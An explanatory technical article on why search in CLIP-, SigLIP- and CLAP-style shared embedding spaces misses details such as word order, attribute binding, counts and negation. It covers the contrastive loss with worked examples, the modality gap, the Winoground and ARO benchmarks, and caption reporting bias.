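# Why Retrieval in Shared Embedding Spaces such as CLIP and CLAP Misses Fine Details

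## How a shared embedding space is trained and searched

A shared embedding space is a vector space into which a model maps different kinds of input, such as photographs, sentences, sound recordings and videos, so that a computer can compare them directly. Each input becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the closer two vectors are in direction, the better the match. OpenAI's CLIP made the technique popular for images and text in 2021, and Microsoft's CLAP applied it to sound a year later. Search tools for pictures and recordings use such models, as do many multimodal language models, which receive images through a CLIP-style encoder.

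Matching in a shared embedding space works well for an item's overall subject but much worse for details, such as which of two objects is red, what is on the left, what is absent or which sound comes first. A search can miss a detail for three reasons. Training may never have rewarded the model for capturing it. The encoder may have picked it up but lost it when compressing the input into one vector. Or the vector may contain the detail in a form that the similarity score doesn't capture. Each problem needs a different fix, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these models learn and how a search uses them.

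### Two encoders and one measure

An embedding is the list of numbers, 512 of them in the smaller CLIP models, that a neural network computes from an input. The individual numbers seldom have a plain meaning. What matters is direction: after training, inputs with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The network that computes the vector is an encoder, and a dual encoder consists of two of them, one for images and one for text. They share no weights, and neither receives the other's input. They meet only at the end, when the model compares their outputs by cosine similarity:

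$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Most systems scale every vector to length one beforehand, so the denominator is 1 and each comparison is a sum of 512 products.

### The contrastive loss, worked through

Before training, the two encoders produce unrelated vectors. The contrastive loss aligns them using only images paired with their accompanying text. Each training step encodes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, giving an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal.

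The loss follows from reading each row of this table as a multiple-choice question: which of the N texts belongs to image i? A softmax turns the similarities in the row into probabilities. Maximising the probability of the right answer is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, and the average over all rows gives the image-to-text half of the loss. In the notation of Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, with x for image vectors and y for text vectors, it is

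$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The text-to-image half is computed the same way down the columns, to identify which of the N images belongs to each text. The full loss is the mean of the two halves. The temperature τ divides every similarity before the softmax, so a small τ magnifies small differences.

A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoders give these similarities:

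| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a cat on a lawn" | "a parked car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Photo of the cat | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Photo of the car | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Dividing the first row by τ = 0.01 gives 30, 27 and 15. The dog caption then gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻¹⁵), about 0.953, the cat caption gets 0.047, and the car caption gets almost nothing. The loss for this row is −log 0.953, or 0.049. The second row's loss is 0.007 and the third's is practically zero, so this half of the loss averages 0.018. At τ = 0.07, the first row's probabilities are 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07, and its loss is 0.57. The same gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity between the dog and cat captions therefore produces a much larger difference in probability at the lower temperature.

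For a wrong caption j, the derivative of row i's loss with respect to the similarity is p(i,j)/τ, where p(i,j) is the softmax probability of that caption. For the right caption, the derivative is (p(i,i) − 1)/τ, which is negative, so training pulls the true pair together. In the example at τ = 0.01, training pushes the cat caption away from the dog photo about 160,000 times as hard as it pushes the car caption. Nearly all the training signal from wrong captions therefore comes from those most similar to the photo, and only captions in the batch contribute. A caption that described this dog on this lawn with one detail wrong would contribute the most, but a random batch hardly ever contains one.

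### CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applied this loss to 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature was learned during training, starting at 0.07 with a floor of 0.01, and the final model's temperature is at that floor.

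The first model tried for CLIP predicted an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing the simpler model's prediction task with the contrastive task made learning a further four times as efficient, because the model only has to pick out which text as a whole goes with an image and need not account for each word.

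For the image encoder, Radford and colleagues tried five ResNets, which process an image through layers of local filters, and three Vision Transformers, which cut it into square patches. The text encoder is a transformer that takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its base size has 12 layers and 63 million parameters.

Each encoder computes many vectors and reduces them to one, a step called pooling. Vosoughi, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Sound Replace Vision in LLaVA With Token Substitution?* that the largest Vision Transformer outputs 576 patch vectors and one summary vector, which gathers information from the patches layer by layer. Only the summary vector goes on to the shared space. The ResNet versions pool with an attention layer that computes a weighted combination of the image regions. The text encoder uses the vector at the end-of-text marker to represent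 the whole sentence. A linear projection then gives the image and text vectors the same number of dimensions.

The trained model can classify images without further training, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot use. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", encodes the sentences, and assigns each image to the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. CLIP reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 needed. Putting the category name into the frame "a photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different frames added another 3.5.

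From the start, zero-shot CLIP did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Radford and colleagues also report in an appendix that they first tried to find duplicate images by looking for near neighbours in the model's own embedding space. They gave up because different objects that people would describe in the same words, such as two footballs or two flowers of one species, had nearly identical embeddings.

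### SigLIP: one yes-or-no question per pair

The softmax makes every similarity in a row depend on all the others, which is awkward when the batch is spread over many chips. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice question with N² separate ones: do this image and this text belong together, yes or no? Their model, SigLIP, minimises

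$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), z is 1 for true pairs and −1 for all others, t does the work of 1/τ, and b is a learned offset. The offset is there because nearly all the answers are "no". Zhai and colleagues start with t = 10 and b = −10. A pair with similarity zero then has a match probability of about 0.000045, close to the actual share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768, which is 0.00003, and training need not spend its first steps correcting a gross overestimate.

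The sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the softmax loss for batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the difference faded above that. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that 32,000 were enough. Performance should have kept rising if larger batches kept adding instructive competitors, so increasing batch size alone looks like a poor way to teach details. The text encoder in the English models also kept at most 16 tokens, so anything later in a caption had no influence on training. The change of loss does not affect search, because multiplying all similarities by t and adding b preserves their order, and a SigLIP index ranks by cosine similarity like any other.

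CLIP and the first SigLIP are old models by 2026 standards, but researchers still work with both. The newer SigLIP 2 adds a training objective that compares images with images. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) examine it alongside CLIP, SigLIP and image-only encoders, and it performs about as well as SigLIP at finding similar images. For sound, CLAP remains a standard model. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) studies its vectors and cites systems that use them to caption recordings and to control audio effects with text.

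### Sound, video and further inputs

The loss is not specific to images. *CLAP* (2022), by Elizalde and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the text encoder and replaces the image encoder with an audio encoder. The audio encoder works on a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time, which a network can process much like an image. The encoder then pools the result into one vector for the whole clip.

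CLIP and CLAP differ mainly in how much data they were trained on. According to *Audio Entailment* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in audio models, Microsoft trained the first CLAP on 128,000 pairs and its 2023 successor on 4.6 million. LAION-CLAP, a separate model from the open-data organisation LAION, used about 630,000. CLIP's training set had 400 million, about 3,000 times as many as the first CLAP's. With fewer pairs, there are fewer chances for two similar recordings with different descriptions to appear in the same batch.

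In early results, a classifier trained on CLAP's frozen encoder identified 93 per cent of the clips in ESC-50, a set of everyday noises such as barking and rain, but only 37 per cent of the spoken words in the Speech Commands set. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the second figure to 97 per cent, so the network was able to tell the words apart, but its training on captions had not put that distinction into the vector in a usable form. People who caption recordings write that someone is speaking far more often than they write which word is spoken.

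To encode a video, a system usually samples frames, encodes each one with an image model and averages the results. Radford and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions across frames on Kinetics-700, a collection of clips showing 700 human actions, and came within one point of a video network trained on 545,000 labelled clips. An average is the same in whatever order the frames come, so a model can score well on this benchmark without using frame order.

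A space can also hold more than two kinds of input without training data for every combination. ImageBind uses images as a hub, pairing them with text, sound and several other signals in training. Text and sound become comparable because both are aligned with images. LanguageBind uses text as the hub instead. The choice of hub affects which details the embeddings keep. Training sound against images encourages its embedding to keep details that help identify the matching image, but does little to preserve the rest.

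Vosoughi and colleagues measured a drawback of this kind when they trained a small network to move the vectors of several audio encoders into CLIP's image space. With ImageBind's audio encoder, the share of AudioCaps sound queries for which the right video ranked first rose from 0.8 to 45.2 per cent. But a language model wrote poorer descriptions from the moved vectors than from the originals. The researchers explain this by arguing from information theory that the mapping cannot add information about the picture and must lose information specific to the sound. The second claim is too strong, since a reversible mapping loses nothing, but the results are consistent with their mapping having lost such information.

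### Searching the space

The system encodes every item in the collection once and stores the vectors. For each search, it encodes the query, computes its cosine similarity with each stored vector and sorts the items by that score.

Encoding the images in advance makes search practical because the neural network then runs only once per query. A model that read the query and each image together would have to run a million times to search a million images. At 512 numbers per image and four bytes per number, a million image embeddings take up about two gigabytes. Comparing one query with all of them requires about 500 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Approximate indexes avoid most of those multiplications by limiting the search to promising regions of the space.

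The drawback is that each item's vector is fixed before any query arrives. It must already contain every detail a future query might mention, in a form that a single dot product can detect.

The usual measure of success is recall at K, written R@K: the share of queries whose correct item is among the first K results. Radford and colleagues reported these figures for CLIP without fine-tuning, on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO:

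| Task | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, image from caption | 68.7 | 90.6 | 95.2 |
| Flickr30k, caption from image | 88.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| COCO, image from caption | 37.8 | 62.4 | 72.2 |
| COCO, caption from image | 58.4 | 81.5 | 88.1 |

The results for the two collections differ partly because the COCO test has 5,000 images and the usual Flickr30k test has 1,000, and a larger collection contains more near matches. In the COCO test, the right image ranks first for fewer than four captions in ten and in the top ten for seven in ten. We would expect this pattern if the score separated different kinds of pictures well but pictures of the same kind poorly, though the figures cannot prove that it does. Collections of assorted photographs rarely contain two that differ only in a detail such as who is holding the umbrella, so a model can reach a high R@K even if it handles such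 details poorly.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so even matching images and texts do not lie close together. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two groups, on a sphere of radius one. They named this defect the modality gap, and it is easily mistaken for the cause of missed details. They also found it in models for video, medical images and protein sequences. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP has it too, and Herzog and Wang found an almost identical separation in SigLIP 2.

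The gap between image and text vectors does not affect the ranking when a text query searches only images. Suppose that each image vector is the sum of a part that depends on the picture and a constant vector c that all images share. An image's score is then the query's dot product with the first part plus its dot product with c. The second term is the same for every image, so it does not change their order. The gap does affect the ranking when the collection also contains texts, because texts have a different constant, which adds more to the score when the query is a text.

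*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by replacing a growing share of the text documents in a collection with screenshots of the same text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect list of ten results, CLIP scored 0.22 with text alone, 0.36 with screenshots alone, and 0.02 when 99 per cent of the documents were screenshots. The few remaining texts, relevant or not, ranked above the screenshots. To correct this, Li and colleagues subtract the average text vector from every text and the average image vector from every image, which removes the two constants. This improved the results on their mixed-search benchmark by up to 26 points.

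The cause of the gap is less clear. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the starting weights. An untrained deep network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so the two groups of embeddings start apart. Training then preserves the distance, because at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, moving the groups closer together increased the loss. But the starting weights don't fully explain the gap, since when they closed it before training, it opened again to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), by Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, concludes that contrastive training itself produces the separation, whatever the inputs.

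Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested that idea with two encoders of the same design, the same starting weights and the same kind of input, distorted views of handwritten digits. A gap of 0.75 appeared at a temperature of 0.01 and all but vanished at 0.09 and above. Their analysis gives a reason. At very low temperatures the loss for one image is roughly

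$$\frac{\max_j (x_i\cdot y_j)-x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau}$$

which is zero if the right text scores highest. If some wrong text scores higher and the model cannot put the order right, it can still reduce the loss by squeezing all the similarities towards one value. That packs the texts into a tight cluster away from the image.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, locate the cause in the data instead. Captions mention only a small part of what an image shows, and the image encoder cannot predict which part that will be. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, since vague captions produce many pairs that no model could rank correctly. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, the pressure keeping the two modalities' embeddings apart disappeared once the mismatched pairs were removed. The question remains open. *Decipher the Modality Gap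 in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations and criticises most of them for relying on small numerical examples.

Closing the gap does not bring back missing details. The constant offset between images and texts is the same for a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere and for one with the colours exchanged, so removing it cannot help match a query to the right picture. Shrinking the gap did not improve ordinary retrieval either when Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a modified loss that takes some of the wrong candidates from the same modality. The gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, but R@1 for finding images from captions stayed at 75.5. Raising the temperature to 0.70 closed the gap almost completely but cut R@1 to 47.9, because a high temperature also removes the pressure to separate close competitors.

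There is also direct evidence that vectors can contain details that comparing them does not pick up. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, could identify which colour belonged to which object from CLIP's image vectors alone and from its text vectors alone, but matching the two by cosine similarity was close to chance. Herzog and Wang found something similar with street scenes. When they reduced CLIP's image vectors to the directions that best separate names of objects, the vectors became worse at finding images with the same weather or time of day, so the full vectors had held some of that information.

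The gap and the neglect of detail may still have a common cause. Schrodi and colleagues trained models on synthetic images of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, and changed only how many of these attributes the captions mentioned. Sparse captions produced both a wider gap and a stronger bias towards the digit itself over its attributes. When an image encoder cannot predict which attributes a caption will mention, training favours encoding what captions nearly always mention.

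## Captions with swapped words: why training rewards the gist

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words, so a model must use word order to tell which one matches a photograph. Two benchmarks from 2022 showed that CLIP and similar models often fail at this. The failure had gone unnoticed because ordinary retrieval tests hardly require models to use word order. The contrastive loss used in training hardly requires it either.

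### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 test items that four experts wrote by hand. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four combinations of image and caption. It passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for each image, the image test if it scores the right image higher for each caption, and the group test if it passes both.

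A model that scored pairs at random would pass the text and image tests a quarter of the time each, because each test requires getting two independent comparisons right. It would pass the group test one time in six, because the two correct pairs must have the two highest scores of the four.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
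| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Best model on each test | 38.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |

CLIP's image score is far below chance, which suggests a systematic error. Thrush and colleagues leave the cause open, but the geometry of a dual encoder offers a likely one. Write t₀ and t₁ for the two caption vectors and v₀ and v₁ for the image vectors. To pass the image test, the model needs

$$t_0\cdot(v_0-v_1)>0\quad\text{and}\quad t_1\cdot(v_0-v_1)<0$$

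If two captions with the same words have nearly the same vector, the two products nearly always have the same sign, so one image scores higher for both captions and the model fails the image test. The text test reverses the roles, so a model fails it when the two images have nearly the same vector. Winoground's images usually differ more than its captions do, which would explain why CLIP's text score is three times its image score. On the few items whose two images come from one photo series, with the same people and background, CLIP's text score fell to 8.7 and its image score to zero.

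However, separate encoding cannot be the whole explanation, because several of the other models process the image and caption together, and they also scored below chance on the image and group tests.

Winoground is also small, and many of its items test more than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5 per cent of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent have unusual wording. A low score therefore doesn't identify which ability a model lacks.

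### ARO

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger and more uniform collection called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. A bag of words is a text reduced to a list of its words without their order. ARO has four parts:

- The relation test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. The model sees an image and chooses between "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog".
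- The attribution test has 28,748 cases, in which two adjectives trade places, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door.
- Two order tests, made from the captions of COCO and Flickr30k, offer the original caption and four scrambled versions of it.

For the relation and attribution tests, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took annotated photographs, kept pairs of objects that each filled at least a quarter of the picture's width and height, and cropped the image to the smallest box around both. Small or hidden objects therefore can't account for the errors. They tested CLIP and three models whose training goes beyond the contrastive loss, and obtained these accuracies in per cent:

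| Test | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | Flava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Attribution | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| COCO order | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Flickr30k order | 20 | 59 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

CLIP performs close to chance on the relation and attribution tests but well above chance on the order tests, so it is not strictly a bag-of-words model. Scrambling a caption changes its similarity score, but too little for CLIP to pick out the original caption reliably.

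The attribution scores probably overstate how well all four models match attributes to objects. A model can prefer the correct caption merely because its word pairs, such as "crouching cat" and "open door", are familiar. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026) found that 79.8 per cent of the correct captions in this test contain pairings that also occur in COCO, compared with 41.8 per cent of the swapped ones.

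### Retrieval without word order

If models handle word order this badly, their good retrieval scores need explaining. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in every COCO caption, so that a query might read "eating the grass horse the", and reran the standard retrieval test. The share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first fell from 30.1 to 20.5 per cent. The starting score is low because this is one of the smaller CLIP models. On Flickr30k, CLIP's score fell from 59.1 to 42.3 per cent, and BLIP's score on COCO fell from 63.5 to 50.5 per cent. Cutting each COCO image into nine pieces and rearranging them lowered CLIP's score by about as much as shuffling the words, to 20.9 per cent.

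These losses are more than "marginal," as Yuksekgonul and colleagues call them, since CLIP ranked the correct match first about a third less often. Still, CLIP found the right COCO image once in five tries with no usable word order, compared with once in 5,000 by guessing. Part of the loss may also come from CLIP's unfamiliarity with scrambled captions, because its training captions were mostly not scrambled. Tejankar and colleagues, whom Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by training models on unordered words from the start. Those models classified images without further training about as well as models trained on whole captions.

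### Why the loss is satisfied too early

Contrastive training is itself a retrieval test in which the model searches the batch for each item's match. If the model can pass this test without using word order, training does little to teach it word order.

Take a CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs and the model's maximum scale factor of 100, which is a temperature of 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the other 32,767. Its loss is

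$$-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+32{,}767\,e^{10}}=\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-20}\right)\approx 0.00007$$

This loss can hardly fall any further. The model could reach it while ignoring word order completely, because none of the wrong captions resembles the right one.

Now add one caption with the same words in the wrong order, and suppose that the model gives it 0.30 as well. The right caption's probability drops to one half and the loss rises to log 2, or about 0.69. The derivative of the loss with respect to the right caption's similarity goes from −0.007 to −50, so the training signal is about 7,400 times as strong. It also has a different content. Leaving out the negligible contribution of the easy captions, the gradient moves the image vector in the direction

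$$50\,(t_{\text{right}}-t_{\text{swapped}})$$

Whatever the two caption vectors have in common cancels out. Both captions mention the horse and the grass, so the model can reduce the loss only through the difference between the captions, which is who eats whom. If the correct caption's similarity were 0.05 higher than the swapped caption's, the loss would fall to 0.007.

Unlike this example, real batches contain some wrong captions that score well above 0.10, but those usually name a different object, so a model can learn to score them lower by recognising objects better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that large training sets are designed to cover many subjects, not to include images whose captions use the same words in different arrangements. Many swapped sentences also describe scenes that nobody photographs.

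A rough calculation shows that a useful competitor would seldom turn up by chance. If ten of the 400 million captions in CLIP's training set are swapped versions of a given caption, which seems generous, about one random batch in 1,200 would contain one of them. Radford and colleagues trained for 32 passes through the data, so each image appeared in about 32 batches, and only about one image in 38 would have shared a batch with such a competitor. A batch of a million pairs would be about thirty times as likely to contain one, but most images would still share a batch with one at most once.

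Ordinary fine-tuning can improve retrieval without improving a model's use of word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with the usual loss, the share of correct images ranked first rose from 30 to 42 per cent, but accuracy on the COCO order test fell from 46 to 36 per cent. Adding captions with swapped words to the training batches raised accuracy on the order test to 86 per cent, though this fix has limits.

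Harder competitors can also be made directly as vectors, without changing the captions. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) took the wrong captions most similar to each image and either mixed two of their vectors or added a little noise to one. For a model trained from scratch on far less data than CLIP, with the temperature held fixed, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 10.1 to 11.0 per cent. But ImageNet tests object recognition, and these competitors are unlikely to teach word order. A blend of two other captions may score well with the image, but it differs from the correct caption in more than word order.

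Evidence also suggests that easy competitors are only part of the problem, and that what captions leave out matters too. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, trained models on synthetic data, controlling what the captions mentioned. They tested binding, the ability to represent which property belongs to which object. Neither larger batches nor deliberately constructed hard negatives produced reliable binding when the captions mentioned few attributes, left out objects and favored whatever stood out, as human captions usually do. With better captions, the models learned binding almost perfectly. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also found that models trained from scratch learned binding once the data covered enough combinations.

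### What people do not write down

People describing a picture leave out most of what they see in predictable ways, a tendency called reporting bias. For example, someone who posts a photograph from a stadium writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field".

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) predicts what captions are likely to omit from the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give no more information than the listener needs. "A cat left of a dog" implies that the position matters, which it seldom does, and leaves unclear whose left is meant. An exact count takes effort and rarely interests the reader. People don't normally mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots. What happened before or after the picture was taken is usually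 obvious or unknown.

To measure this, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion English captions from the web, for keywords such as "right of". Because the keywords also match irrelevant phrases such as "right of way", they checked 100 matches of each type by hand and scaled the counts down accordingly. By their estimate, 0.1 per cent of the captions describe a spatial relation that is visible in the image, 0.1 per cent a negation, 0.2 per cent a relation in time and 1.7 per cent a count. By comparison, 3.2 per cent contain the word "black".

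Reporting bias makes spatial language rare, but even one caption in a thousand comes to about two million captions, so the models did have examples. Most of these taught them little, because random batches rarely include a caption with the same objects in a different arrangement. If no other caption in the batch puts the cat on the right of the dog, the model can match "a cat left of a dog" to its image just by finding the cat and the dog.

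Kamath and colleagues then tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, on four multiple-choice tests:

- The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, and the options are "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- The counting test has 507 images, with captions that differ only in a number from 2 to 10.
- The negation test has 800 cropped objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", one of them true.
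- The time test has 200 images and asks whether the scene comes before or after an event.

The accuracies of the smallest and the largest OpenCLIP model, in per cent, were:

| Test | Chance | Smallest model | Largest model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 25.0 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Counting | 11.1 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 100 |
| Negation | 25.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 100 |
| Time | 50.0 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 100 |

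Only counting improved clearly with size, and captions mention counts more often than the other three. But the counting images come from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training, which may explain some of the advantage.

The study also compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, in the number of training pairs (80 million, 400 million or two billion) and in how many examples they processed. Errors on ImageNet fell steeply with more computation, but errors on the spatial and time tests did not fall. Errors on negation fell slightly and stayed around 87 per cent. Counting kept improving, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation, if the trend held. Adding translated captions from other languages raised the negation score from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent but lowered the other three scores, and counting dropped from 43.4 to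 23.3.

These results show only a correlation between weak skills and rare captions. To show that captioners omit these details out of habit, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 of the captions described a position, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 a relation in time. When the instructions asked for all four, the numbers rose to 14, 39, 52 and 44. Longer captions alone did not have this effect. Instructions that requested counts and positions produced many of both but hardly any relations in time.

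Kamath and colleagues did not train a new CLIP on captions of this sort, which would be very expensive. Instead, they fine-tuned a multimodal language model, LLaVA-1.5, on 26,000 examples, of which 39 per cent involved counting. It reached 54.4 per cent on the counting test, compared with 50.7 per cent when fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data. The difference is about 19 of the 507 images, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

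### The label outweighs the description

Captions nearly always name the main object, and Schrodi and colleagues attribute CLIP's preference for objects to this. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how strong the preference is.

They classified images with two kinds of prompt. Accuracy, averaged over three datasets and three versions of CLIP, was 78.2 per cent when the prompts gave only the category, such as "a photo of a bird", and 24.3 per cent when they gave only descriptive details, such as "a red beak and striped wings". The comparison is not quite fair to CLIP, because a language model wrote the details and many of them fit more than one category, as a fluffy tail fits more than one breed of dog.

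A second measurement does not depend on how well the details identify the category. Xue and colleagues compared the scores of prompts with a fitting detail, such as "a bird with a red beak", and prompts with an unfitting one, such as "a bird with blue wheels". With cosine similarities multiplied by 100, the unfitting detail lowered the score by only 0.23 points on average over six datasets, while a wrong category lowered it by 5.91. In a softmax at CLIP's usual scale, a prompt with the fitting detail is therefore 1.3 times as probable as one with the unfitting detail, and a prompt with the right category is about 370 times as probable as one with the wrong category. For flower photographs, the prompts with unfitting details scored slightly higher than those with fitting ones.

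In a search, then, a picture of a bird without the requested red beak scores almost as high as one with it, and small differences in lighting or composition can easily reverse their order. Xue and colleagues strengthened the response to details by cropping the image at random, so that a beak or a tail filled more of the frame. The encoder can therefore recognise at least some of these parts, but gives them little weight when the whole animal is in view.

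### Small changes to a query

If the score depends mostly on which words a query contains, changing the words should alter the search results more than reordering them. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 queries from TRECVID, a long-running evaluation of video search, against about a million video frames. They altered each query in ways meant to preserve its meaning and compared the new ranking with the old one for seven CLIP-style models.

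Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the two lists of results. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords also changed the results considerably. Shuffling the remaining words changed them less than cutting the others had, as the bag-of-words account predicts. Tran and Rossetto did not shuffle complete sentences, so the shuffling result applies only to shortened queries.

Even a full stop at the end of a query changed which frames came first. To separate such overreactions from real changes of meaning, Tran and Rossetto define a brittleness index:

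$$\mathcal{B}=\log\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the two versions}}$$

Instability is how much the two rankings disagree, with more weight on the top places. Both distances are cosine distances between text vectors. Brittleness was highest for changes to punctuation and capital letters, which barely moved the query vector but changed the ranking disproportionately. A model with a large language model as its text encoder performed better on paraphrases but poorly on shortened queries.

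A ranking can change without getting worse. Among a million frames, hundreds may suit a query about equally well, and a tiny shift in scores is enough to reorder them. But such close scores also make details easy to lose, because a detail that changes the score by 0.23 points can be outweighed by the effect of a synonym or a comma.

### Why even a perfect score gives no guarantee

The argument so far is that training does little to make models learn word order. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, arguing that even an encoder that minimises the training loss perfectly may be unable to detect swapped words.

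They start from a model of how image–caption pairs arise. A hidden variable z holds the meaning that image and caption share. The image adds details of its own, and the caption emerges token by token, each token depending on z and on the tokens before it. Chen and colleagues further assume that the functions turning hidden variables into images and tokens are smooth and reversible, that the variables have continuous distributions, and that the supply of training pairs is infinite. Real words are discrete, so the theory works with continuous token vectors instead. In place of the contrastive loss it uses the form that the loss approaches with unlimited data:

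$$\mathcal{L}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(X)\|-H(f(x))-H(g(X))$$

Here f encodes the image x and g encodes the caption X, a sequence of token vectors. The first term pulls matching pairs together. The entropies H reward spreading the vectors out, which prevents the encoders from giving every input the same vector. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the best encoders recover z up to a reversible transformation.

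More than one text encoder can reach this minimum. "A white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" mean the same, so a good encoder should give them the same vector. An encoder can do this by representing which animal has which colour or, more crudely, by treating words in exchangeable positions as interchangeable. The cruder encoder also gives the same vector to "a white dog and a black cat play", even though its meaning is different. Chen and colleagues call such an encoder pseudo-optimal and prove that one exists for swapped words. They prove similar results for replaced words ("the grass under a horse" and "the grass on a horse") and added words ("flowers" and "no flowers"). The pseudo-optimal encoder has the same loss as the good one, so minimising the loss does not favour either.

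This can hold only if the training data lack examples that distinguish the two captions. If the data included the caption about the white dog and the black cat with a matching photograph, the image encoder would give that photograph a different vector from the first one. A text encoder that gave both captions the same vector could not match both images, which would raise the loss. The theorem therefore makes the argument about easy competitors more precise but does not provide a separate cause, because when the data never contrast two arrangements, the loss does not determine how the encoder treats them.

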